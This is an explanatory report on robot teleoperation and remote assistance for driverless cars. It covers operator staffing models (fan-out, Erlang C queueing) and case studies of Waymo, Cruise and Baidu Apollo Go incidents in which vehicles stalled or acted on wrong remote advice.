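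1. The robot stays in its fallback when the connection returns. A working link alone never restarts a movement.
2. The robot closes the old session and gives one operator a new session number. It rejects every command with another number, which also removes old commands still waiting in the network.
3. The robot sends a live picture, a list of what each hand is holding, and a report of anything it moved during the gap.
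4. The operator watches a replay if something has changed, and confirms what the hands are holding.
5. The operator's hands line up with the robot's, or the software sets the current pose as the new starting point.
6. The operator asks for control, the robot confirms, and the station displays the confirmation. The robot's light changes for the people in the room.
7. The robot starts slowly and raises its speed limit once the operator's first movements have gone as intended.

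If the link drops for two seconds and nothing moves, an operator who remembers the scene might need only a few seconds to complete the full procedure. Skipping it would save little time, and a sudden jump of the robot's hand could break the glass that the fallback had kept safe. But if the robot loses its link several times an hour, even a short procedure becomes tiresome, and operators may start to confirm without looking. In that case, the robot could use a shorter procedure when its hands are empty and the full one when it is holding something.

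## How many operators does a robot fleet need?

A fleet of 200 home robots would need about 15 operators on duty if each robot requested help once an hour and each request took three minutes to handle. The operators would be busy only two-thirds of the time. Ten could handle the same work if requests arrived at even intervals, but they arrive at random, and a robot that needs help while every operator is busy has to wait mid-task. These figures are calculated, not measured in a working home service.

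### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, which they call interaction effort because much of it is thinking, is how long a person then needs to get the robot working properly again. The two times give the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up:

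attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that needs three minutes of help every hour has a neglect time of 57 minutes. It takes up 5% of an operator's time, so its fan-out is 20, and 200 such robots would need 10 operators.

In teleoperation, neglect time (how long a robot can work unattended) is close to zero, and fan-out (how many robots one operator can run) is close to 1. BGR wrote that a task lasting more than 30 seconds was probably too much for NEO to handle alone. If a robot can work for half a minute and then needs five minutes of help, its fan-out is 1.1, so one operator cannot run two of them.

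A longer neglect time does not always mean a better robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets no more work done.

Interaction time is also hard to measure, because nobody can see when an operator is thinking about a particular robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how many robots a person keeps active and calculate the interaction effort from that number. Suppose an operator uses the controls for three minutes per request but can keep only 12 of the example robots working. The formula gives an interaction time of about five minutes, so about two minutes per request go to something else, such as studying the scene.

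The basic formula assumes that help starts the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine waits because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each robot in the example waited two minutes, fan-out would fall from 20 to about 12, and the fleet would need about 16 operators. Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with people supervising four simulated drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

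Operators may also check on a robot more often than necessary. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. If the operator checks every ten minutes on a robot that could work alone for 57 minutes, fan-out falls even though the robot is just as capable. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

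Cummings and Mitchell's formula takes the wait time as an input, but the wait depends on how many operators are on duty. Queueing theory can be used to calculate the wait for a given number of operators.

### The Erlang C formula

The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait because every operator is busy. It is named after A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges. The table defines its symbols.

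| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Requests a minute from the whole fleet | 3.33 |
| μ | Requests one operator can complete a minute | 0.33 |
| A = λ / μ | Offered load, the average number of operators the work would keep busy | 10 |
| c | Operators on duty | 12 |
| ρ = A / c | Utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy | 0.83 |
| k! | The product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1 | 4! = 24 |

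The formula in TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models* is easier to follow in two parts:

S = 1 + A + A² / 2! + … + A^(c−1) / (c−1)!

B = (A^c / c!) × 1 / (1 − ρ)

Here S covers all the situations in which at least one operator is free, and B covers those in which none is. The results are

probability of waiting = B / (S + B)

mean wait = probability of waiting / (c × μ − λ)

With 12 operators, S is about 15,350 and B is about 12,530, so 45% of requests wait. The operators can complete four requests a minute and 3.33 arrive, which leaves spare capacity of 0.67 requests a minute. Dividing 0.45 by 0.67 gives a mean wait of 0.67 minutes, or 40 seconds. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of operators.

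| Operators | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | The queue never settles | – | – |
| 11 | 91% | 68% | 2 min | 35% |
| 12 | 83% | 45% | 40 s | 12% |
| 13 | 77% | 29% | 17 s | 4% |
| 14 | 71% | 17% | 8 s | 1% |
| 15 | 67% | 10% | 4 s | 0.4% |

The ten operators suggested by fan-out would have no spare capacity to clear a queue after a busy spell. The Erlang C formula applies only if the load is smaller than the number of operators. *Function Reference*, the documentation for a software version of the formula, states the same condition.

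The mean wait includes requests that were answered immediately. With 12 operators, robots that have to wait do so for an average of 90 seconds. About 24 requests an hour wait longer than two minutes, the break-even time in the earlier hot pan example. With 15 operators, fewer than one request an hour waits that long.

Fifteen is also the smallest team in the table with a utilisation below 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse.

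A rise in demand can quickly overwhelm a team with little spare capacity. If requests increased by half, five would arrive each minute and 12 operators would fall behind by one request a minute. After half an hour, about 30 robots would be waiting, and the team would need another 45 minutes to clear the queue once demand returned to normal. The real queue would grow a little more slowly than this, because a robot that is already waiting does not send a new request. Even 15 operators would have no spare capacity, because they can complete exactly five requests a minute.

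Slow connections have a similar effect because they make each request take longer. If delay stretched the average request from three minutes to four, the load would rise to 13.3. Twelve operators could not keep up, and the mean wait with 15 would rise from 4 seconds to about 80. A company could therefore need more operators when its customers' Wi-Fi gets worse, even if its robots request help no more often.

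Small fleets need more operators per robot because a small team is more likely to have all its members busy at once. With two operators for 20 robots, a third of requests would wait, for three minutes on average. With 20 operators for 200 robots, the same ratio, only 0.4% would wait.

### When many robots ask at once

Erlang C assumes that robots request help independently of one another. This assumption fails when many robots need help for the same reason. An internet provider's network can fail across a whole district, or a faulty software update can make every robot misjudge the same kind of cupboard handle. Dirty dishes after dinner also cause many requests at once, but a company can predict that peak and add staff.

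Suppose a network failure cuts off 60 of the 200 robots. They cannot ask for help while the link is down, so the operators have less to do than usual. When the link returns, all 60 ask at once. Fifteen operators start on the first 15 requests and complete about five a minute, so the last robot waits about nine minutes. If this happened once a day, it would add only 60 requests to the usual 4,800 and raise the average load by about 1%, so a manager who looked only at averages would still expect waits of a few seconds.

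To reach all 60 robots within about two minutes, the company would need 36 operators, more than twice the normal shift. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Daw and Hampshire (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, address this problem for driverless vehicles. They model requests that arrive in large batches and calculate the probability that the batches exceed the support centre's capacity. A company can then decide what probability it will accept and hire enough operators to stay within it.

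The robots' own fallbacks can reduce the number that need help at once. If 50 of the 60 robots have put down what they were holding and can resume their chores alone, only ten need an operator. But if the fallback always ends with a call for help, every robot cut off by a network failure will need one. Requests from driverless cars in San Francisco backed up in this way when many of the cars needed help at once.

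### Which robot gets help first?

An operator should help a robot holding a slipping glass before one that needs to be told where to put a colander. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that attending late to a high-priority task can have catastrophic consequences in time-critical work.

A priority queue sends each free operator to the most urgent request. Suppose a fifth of the requests in the 12-operator example are urgent, and operators finish their current request before taking another. The mean wait for urgent requests falls from 40 seconds to 8, while the mean wait for the others rises to 49. Priority makes the most difference in an overload. If total demand rises by half, the queue of ordinary requests keeps growing, but urgent ones still wait only about 20 seconds on average.

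These benefits depend on correct labels. If robots marked every request as urgent, the queue would work as if it had no priorities. An ordinary request can also become urgent when a battery runs low or a grip weakens, so its priority should rise as it waits. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a system that estimated how soon each mobile robot would stop and used those estimates to decide where to send help. A home robot could report an estimate of how many seconds it can safely hold an object.

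Hoque and colleagues studied how to assign operators when their help also trains the robots. All the robots in a fleet share one learned policy, and each intervention provides new examples for it. The researchers rate an assignment method by its return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × tasks completed / (1 + human time spent)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. Their best method first helps robots that have failed and need a reset, then robots in unfamiliar situations, then robots at risk of failing. It also sets a minimum time for each intervention, so that people do not keep switching between robots. At the start of training, it leaves failed robots idle, because an early policy would soon fail again and the time is better spent showing the other robots what to do.

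In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The robots either walked or turned a cube in one hand, and the supervisors were also programs. In the cube task, the method led to more resets than some alternatives. The researchers suspect that the task was too hard for the robots, so they could drop the cube again after each reset.

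The advantage was small in a physical test, in which two people helped four robot arms push blocks. Several pushes were often equally good, so a robot could be uncertain about which one to copy without needing help. Resets also required someone to move the block by hand. A home robot that has fallen over may likewise need a person in the house, no matter how many remote operators are free.

Hoque and colleagues assume that people understand each new scene perfectly and switch between robots instantly, with no network delay. If each three-minute request also included the 15-second takeover estimated earlier, the mean wait with 12 operators would rise from 40 seconds to about 108.

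Software can help operators choose which robot to attend to by learning from their earlier choices. Hoque and colleagues describe work by Swamy and others in which software observed how a person divided their attention among four robots, then helped them supervise 12.

### Appointments and on-demand rescue

1X avoids most random demand for NEO's experts because owners book them in advance. When all the experts are busy, the company can offer another time.

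If 200 owners each book three hours a week, the company needs 600 operator hours a week. An operator who spends 30 hours a week at the controls can cover ten owners, so 20 operators are enough if the bookings are spread out. If every owner wanted only weekday sessions between 5 and 9 p.m., 30 operators would have to work at the same time. The company would probably offer fewer evening sessions instead.

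On-demand rescue costs more because someone has to be ready at every hour. Keeping 15 operator positions filled around the clock takes 2,520 hours a week, or 84 operators at 30 hours each, before holidays and illness. Those 84 operators would cover short rescues for the 200 robots, but not long sessions of folding laundry.

A robot may need help between appointments, or its session may run into the operator's next booking. A service that relies on appointments therefore needs either a few operators in reserve or robots that can always leave their work in a safe state.

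A company could combine the two services by letting operators pause a booked chore to answer an urgent request. On average, five of the 15 on-demand operators are idle, or 840 hours a week, which is more than the 600 hours of bookings. But adding the bookings would keep operators busy about 90% of the time, above the 70% at which their performance tends to suffer. Every interruption would also add two handovers, one when the operator leaves the chore and one when they return.

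### Nights, time zones and tired operators

Demand falls at night, but the number of operators cannot fall in proportion. If only 20 of the 200 robots are working at 3 a.m., the load is 1. Three operators would keep the mean wait to about 8 seconds, but that is about seven robots per operator, compared with 13 during the day. A company could reduce the night shift further by limiting robots to chores they can safely interrupt, such as folding towels.

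Serving customers in several time zones can spread the work more evenly. When it is 7 p.m. in Prague, it is 10 a.m. in California, so an American day shift could cover a European evening. Staff abroad can also cover the American night, but distance can add delay. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in six US cities, has centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 ms for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. The extra 100 ms each way adds 200 ms to the round trip. This matters little for Waymo, whose cars keep control of their own movements, but a teleoperated robot would take about 10 seconds longer to handle each object if delay slowed it as much as in the earlier peg-passing experiment.

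The most detailed public accounts of operators' working hours come from letters that driverless vehicle companies sent to a US senator in early 2026. Aurora's remote assistants support its driverless trucks in 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's letter describes shifts of eight and a quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and half an hour for lunch. Its assistants are active for just under seven of those hours. Tesla's assistants spend about seven and a half hours per shift in their seats and work at most five days in a row.

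Waymo's staff work overlapping shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. and 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., so the first team does not leave before the next is ready. A tired agent can log out at any time, and the software stops assigning them requests. This works because a typical request takes seconds. An operator in the middle of a chore would have to make the robot put down whatever it was holding before logging out.

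Headsets could make shifts harder to staff. Operators in the headset sessions described earlier reported discomfort after an average of less than 20 minutes. A three-minute rescue fits into that time, but an hour of laundry would need several breaks or changes of operator.

A company can also reduce demand when it is short of staff. According to its letter, the robotaxi company Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are at each centre. If they are too busy, it can bring in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer vehicles available. A home robot service could reduce demand by having robots postpone tasks that may need an operator, such as handling wine glasses, until the queue is shorter.

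### What published staffing ratios count

Published ratios can differ by a factor of 60 because they include different people and vehicles. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The 70 agents include the team that responds to collisions and coordinates towing, but not the mechanics and other staff who work on the vehicles. The fleet figure includes vehicles that are charging or parked.

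A company must also employ many more agents than are on duty at any one time. If each agent works 30 hours a week, keeping 70 on duty around the clock would take about 390 people.

Waymo's figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 700,000 minutes of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each trip. The true average must be lower, since agents wait between requests.

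Shortly after Cruise, another robotaxi company, stopped driverless operations in late 2023, it told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Gizmodo reports that the cars were remotely assisted 2 to 4% of the time, typically once every four to five miles. According to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, the company also said that assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds.

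A car that needs help 2 to 4% of the time has a fan-out of 25 to 50, so Cruise employed considerably more assistants than fan-out alone would suggest. Cruise's figures roughly agree with the Erlang C formula. By that formula, 11 assistants serving 200 cars that need help 3% of the time would answer about 95% of requests immediately.

The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each vehicle, according to a passage quoted on the mailing list Nexa (2023). This is much less flattering than Cruise's own ratio, but they could both be right, since the newspaper's figure covers a "vast operations staff" and Cruise's covers remote assistants during driverless operation.

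| Company and source | Vehicles per person | People counted | Vehicles counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 (Waymo) | About 43 | Remote assistance agents on duty | Whole fleet |
| Cruise, 2023 (Gizmodo) | 15 to 20 | Remote assistants during driverless operation | Driverless cars |
| Cruise, 2023 (New York Times, quoted by Nexa) | About 0.7 | Operations workers | Vehicles they supported |

None of these ratios is for teleoperation, and figures for other robots are scarce. Hoque and colleagues name Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies whose robots get help from remote people, but give no ratios for them. 1X describes Expert Mode but does not say how many experts there are or how many robots each one serves.

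How often robots request help would be more informative than a ratio, because anyone who also knew how long each request took could calculate the operators' workload. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) for this figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, states that all seven refused to disclose it. In its letter, Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it reveals little because the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The company also says that requests per mile have fallen over time. Without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much Waymo's ratio reflects cars that need little help rather than agents who are nearly always busy.

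## What happened when driverless cars waited for remote help or lost it?

Driverless cars that could not get remote help have mostly stopped where they were, often in a traffic lane. Sometimes the cause was a network problem, and sometimes too many cars requested help at once. One car received a wrong answer from its remote agent. Another dragged a pedestrian while carrying out its own safety manoeuvre.

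### The San Francisco blackout, hour by hour

The best-documented case is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may proceed and waits at the intersection until the agent replies.

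Most of the known times come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. San Francisco replied two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event | Account |
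|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross these intersections without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic, which firefighters have to move | City |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | City |
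| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, replies slow down, and some cars stay at dark intersections | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way | City |
| 5:28 p.m. | Staff call the hotline to have that car moved | City |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and one of them is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
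| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 5:55 p.m. | Staff call again to ask when someone will move the car blocking the ambulance | City |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak | City |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 p.m., but Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that her staff had problems with the cars almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car at the substation supports her account, although the city's records do not show whether it was waiting for a remote agent.

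Waymo has not explained why requests surged at 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. The sun sets at about that time in San Francisco in late December, so unlit signals may have become harder for the cars to recognise. The outage may also have spread, or traffic may have become more chaotic.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure". At the hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo also said the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

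The suspension did not clear the streets quickly, because cars that were already stuck still needed a response from remote staff, a clear road or someone to retrieve them. Reports to the city peaked in the two hours after the suspension, and dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about 8 p.m.

### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the outage area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, 63 in all according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. SFCTA's summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

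The 96% figure counts stops that ended without manual retrieval, however long they lasted. It would include a car that blocked an intersection for 40 minutes and then drove away. At two minutes each, the stops would add up to 53 hours, and the true total must be higher. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The number of stops may also overstate the problem. Waymo says in its filing that the count includes cars held up by other drivers, ordinary congestion and merging traffic, and the 63 retrievals include cars parked out of the way. The regulator counts a stop when the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that only an expert reviewing each stop could tell whether the help was necessary.

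At a regulatory conference in January, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the total, while maintaining that such data is confidential.

The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) believes the true numbers were higher, because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports.

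The ambulance in the timeline arrived 40 minutes late. The city does not report what happened to the patient. The fire crew on Grant Avenue was an additional unit, and the first unit had already reached the fire.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline that lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call took 53 minutes, most of it on hold, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. The city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than usual that day, and dispatchers couldn't do other urgent work while they waited for Waymo.

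Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after Mayor Daniel Lurie sent a text message. During the blackout, Lurie again had to contact the company directly, and he said it took the cars off the road when he asked.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars by hand, while the city documented at least four in which they moved a driverless car. Waymo may not have recorded some of the city's cases, or some may have involved another company's cars.

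### Did the mobile network fail?

The mobile network probably contributed to the delays, but public evidence does not show how much. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, and that experts, who did not have data from the cars, suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote agents.

The strongest evidence comes from a Waymo spokesperson, who wrote two days after the blackout that the size of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo later blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog. The company's filing gives the same explanation, and neither document mentions connectivity.

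In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offers three possible causes of the jams, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have lost their connection, the queue of requests may have overwhelmed the remote agents, or the cars may have rejected the agents' advice. He adds that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can make delays keep growing. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free the cars in a particular order.

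The network probably did not fail completely, because Waymo received many requests from its cars and says it later directed the fleet to pull over and park. Some cars could still have been in areas without coverage, and others could have had a connection too slow for video.

The published figures also make it hard to blame the backlog on dark signals alone. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place in one hour and each had needed an answer, the agents would have received about 117 requests a minute. Seventy agents, the number Waymo later said it had on duty, could answer 140 a minute if each answer took 30 seconds.

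This calculation is rough because the 30 seconds is an assumption, Waymo had other cities to serve, and cars stuck in traffic may also have requested help. But it suggests that answers took longer than usual, that cars sent repeated requests, or that fewer agents were available. A poor connection could have caused the slow answers or the repeated requests.

The available evidence suggests that the main failure was in the queue for remote help, and that the network probably contributed. The cars' fallback was to stay at the intersection while they waited for confirmation, so slow answers led to blocked roads. Smith questions whether pausing in an active traffic lane should count as a stable, stopped state (a minimal risk condition). He says that a car that does this when a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than Waymo claims.

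### What Waymo changed after the blackout

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote agents. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there can cross dark intersections without contacting an agent (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can react before a long queue forms.

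Waymo has also changed how it communicates with the city. According to SFCTA, the company has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Cooper admitted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that Waymo "did not perform well" and said it would keep a line open for large events.

These measures should help in another blackout, but it is less certain how Waymo would cope with a different emergency. If an earthquake blocked streets with rubble, cars might send thousands of requests for remote help that the blackout setting does not cover. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, whose work on fan-out appears in the previous section, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo declined to tell the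 March hearing when it would have more capacity to respond.

Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports similar disruption during a storm in November 2026, when several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo temporarily paused service again. The cause may have been the cars' limited driving ability rather than a failure of remote help.

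### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and then passed it illegally because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

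A school bus had stopped to pick up children shortly before 8 a.m., with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with no passengers was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

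The car's connection worked, but the remote agent who answered its request misjudged the situation. If no answer had arrived, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, so a long wait for an agent would have been safer for the children.

The investigators have not explained the agent's mistake. The agent had to answer two questions at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could have referred to either. The agent may also have inferred from the cars driving past that the signals were off. Both explanations are guesses, but a clearer screen with separate questions about the bus and its signals could address them.

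The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent saw outdated information because of network delay. Ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation because the delay to Waymo's American centres is usually a fraction of a second, and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out while several cars passed. A frozen picture is still possible because the preliminary account does not describe what the agent saw.

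According to the same report, driverless car companies promise that their software will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but the car in Austin accepted one that was both wrong and illegal. The companies' promise is hardest to keep when a car needs help with something it cannot determine itself, because the software then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

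Remote agents do not seem to be the main reason Waymo's cars pass school buses. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to fix their software. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

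### Cruise's stalled cars and its pullover crash

In August 2023, several Cruise cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise said a large event had strained the mobile network and delayed the connection to its cars. The Outside Lands music festival was taking place in Golden Gate Park, on the other side of the city.

If Cruise's explanation is right, the mobile network was still running but overloaded. Thousands of people sharing videos can use up a network's capacity while phones still show a signal. The cars' fallback also contributed to the problem because it left them in the road. Cruise later reported fast response times, but those figures also cover many ordinary sessions, so they are a poor guide to response times on such an evening.

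In the months before California regulators approved commercial service that August, San Francisco's transport and fire officials reported dozens of cases of robotaxis blocking traffic, according to Fortune.

The second failure, in October 2023, was much more serious. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her along the road.

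Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. The failure was in the fallback manoeuvre, which did not need a network connection or an agent's permission. Faster remote help would have prevented the movement only if someone could have stopped the car within seconds.

The crash shows why "pull over" is not always a safe command. Moving to the kerb would have helped the stalled cars in August and many of Waymo's cars during the blackout. After a collision, however, the car first has to confirm that nobody is underneath it or caught on it. If it cannot, staying still is usually better, even in a traffic lane.

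Cruise's business did not survive the aftermath. The company lost its permit and eventually ceased operations, as Cyprus Mail reports.

### The mass stop in Wuhan

A large group of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first stops at 8:57 p.m. GDN Online reported that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

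The cars stopped in the road instead of pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global mentions minor collisions. The doors still opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the traffic around them.

Some passengers struggled to get help. One spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries drove past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which he showed that his calls from the car's screen were cut off automatically. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a stranded passenger who had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

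FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes another passenger's account. The screen in his car displayed a driving system fault and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so he pressed the emergency button. An employee answered within seconds and told him that the network had failed and that he could get out.

The cause remains unconfirmed. Wuhan police described a suspected system failure. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated, without naming a source, that the cars had stopped in place because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed it.

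If the July article is right, the cars lost their connection to the company's servers, and the fallback then left the cars in dangerous places. That connection can fail even when the mobile network is working. A second SIM card would help a car in an area with poor coverage, but it would not help if the server had crashed. The passengers' difficulty in reaching anyone also suggests that the support line was overloaded or broken.

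A failure of the whole platform would not fully explain the police officer's figure, though. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so 100 stopped cars would be at most a tenth of the fleet. Many of the others may have been parked, the figure may have been far too low, or the fault may have affected only some of the cars.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Bloomberg later reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles, but Reuters could not verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*. In August the cars returned to three of Wuhan's outlying districts. FintecDaily reported that customers in one district could complete trips normally, but customers in another waited a long time without getting a car.

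## Which lessons from driverless cars apply in a home?

Most of the rules that protect a driverless car from a bad link apply only partly to a home robot. The car can usually drive without its operator, but the robot may need one for the whole chore and may be holding something when the link drops. The evidence for these rules comes from cars, and so far the only basis for applying them in a home is reasoning and simple calculations.

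### How the companies limit their dependence on the link

Seven driverless vehicle companies described these rules in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. At six of the companies, operators advise the vehicle but do not drive it.

In its letter, Motional says that when one of its robotaxis meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, the car stops and sends the operator a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again just before moving and stays where it is if something is in the way.

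The last check matters because advice can be out of date by the time it arrives. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and its system blocks expired commands. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited before following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

| Company | What the operator can do | What the vehicle does if contact fails |
|---|---|---|
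| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No description in the letter |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops under control |
| Nuro | Give limited input, which the car can override | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it | No description in the letter |
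| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Can pull over without help |

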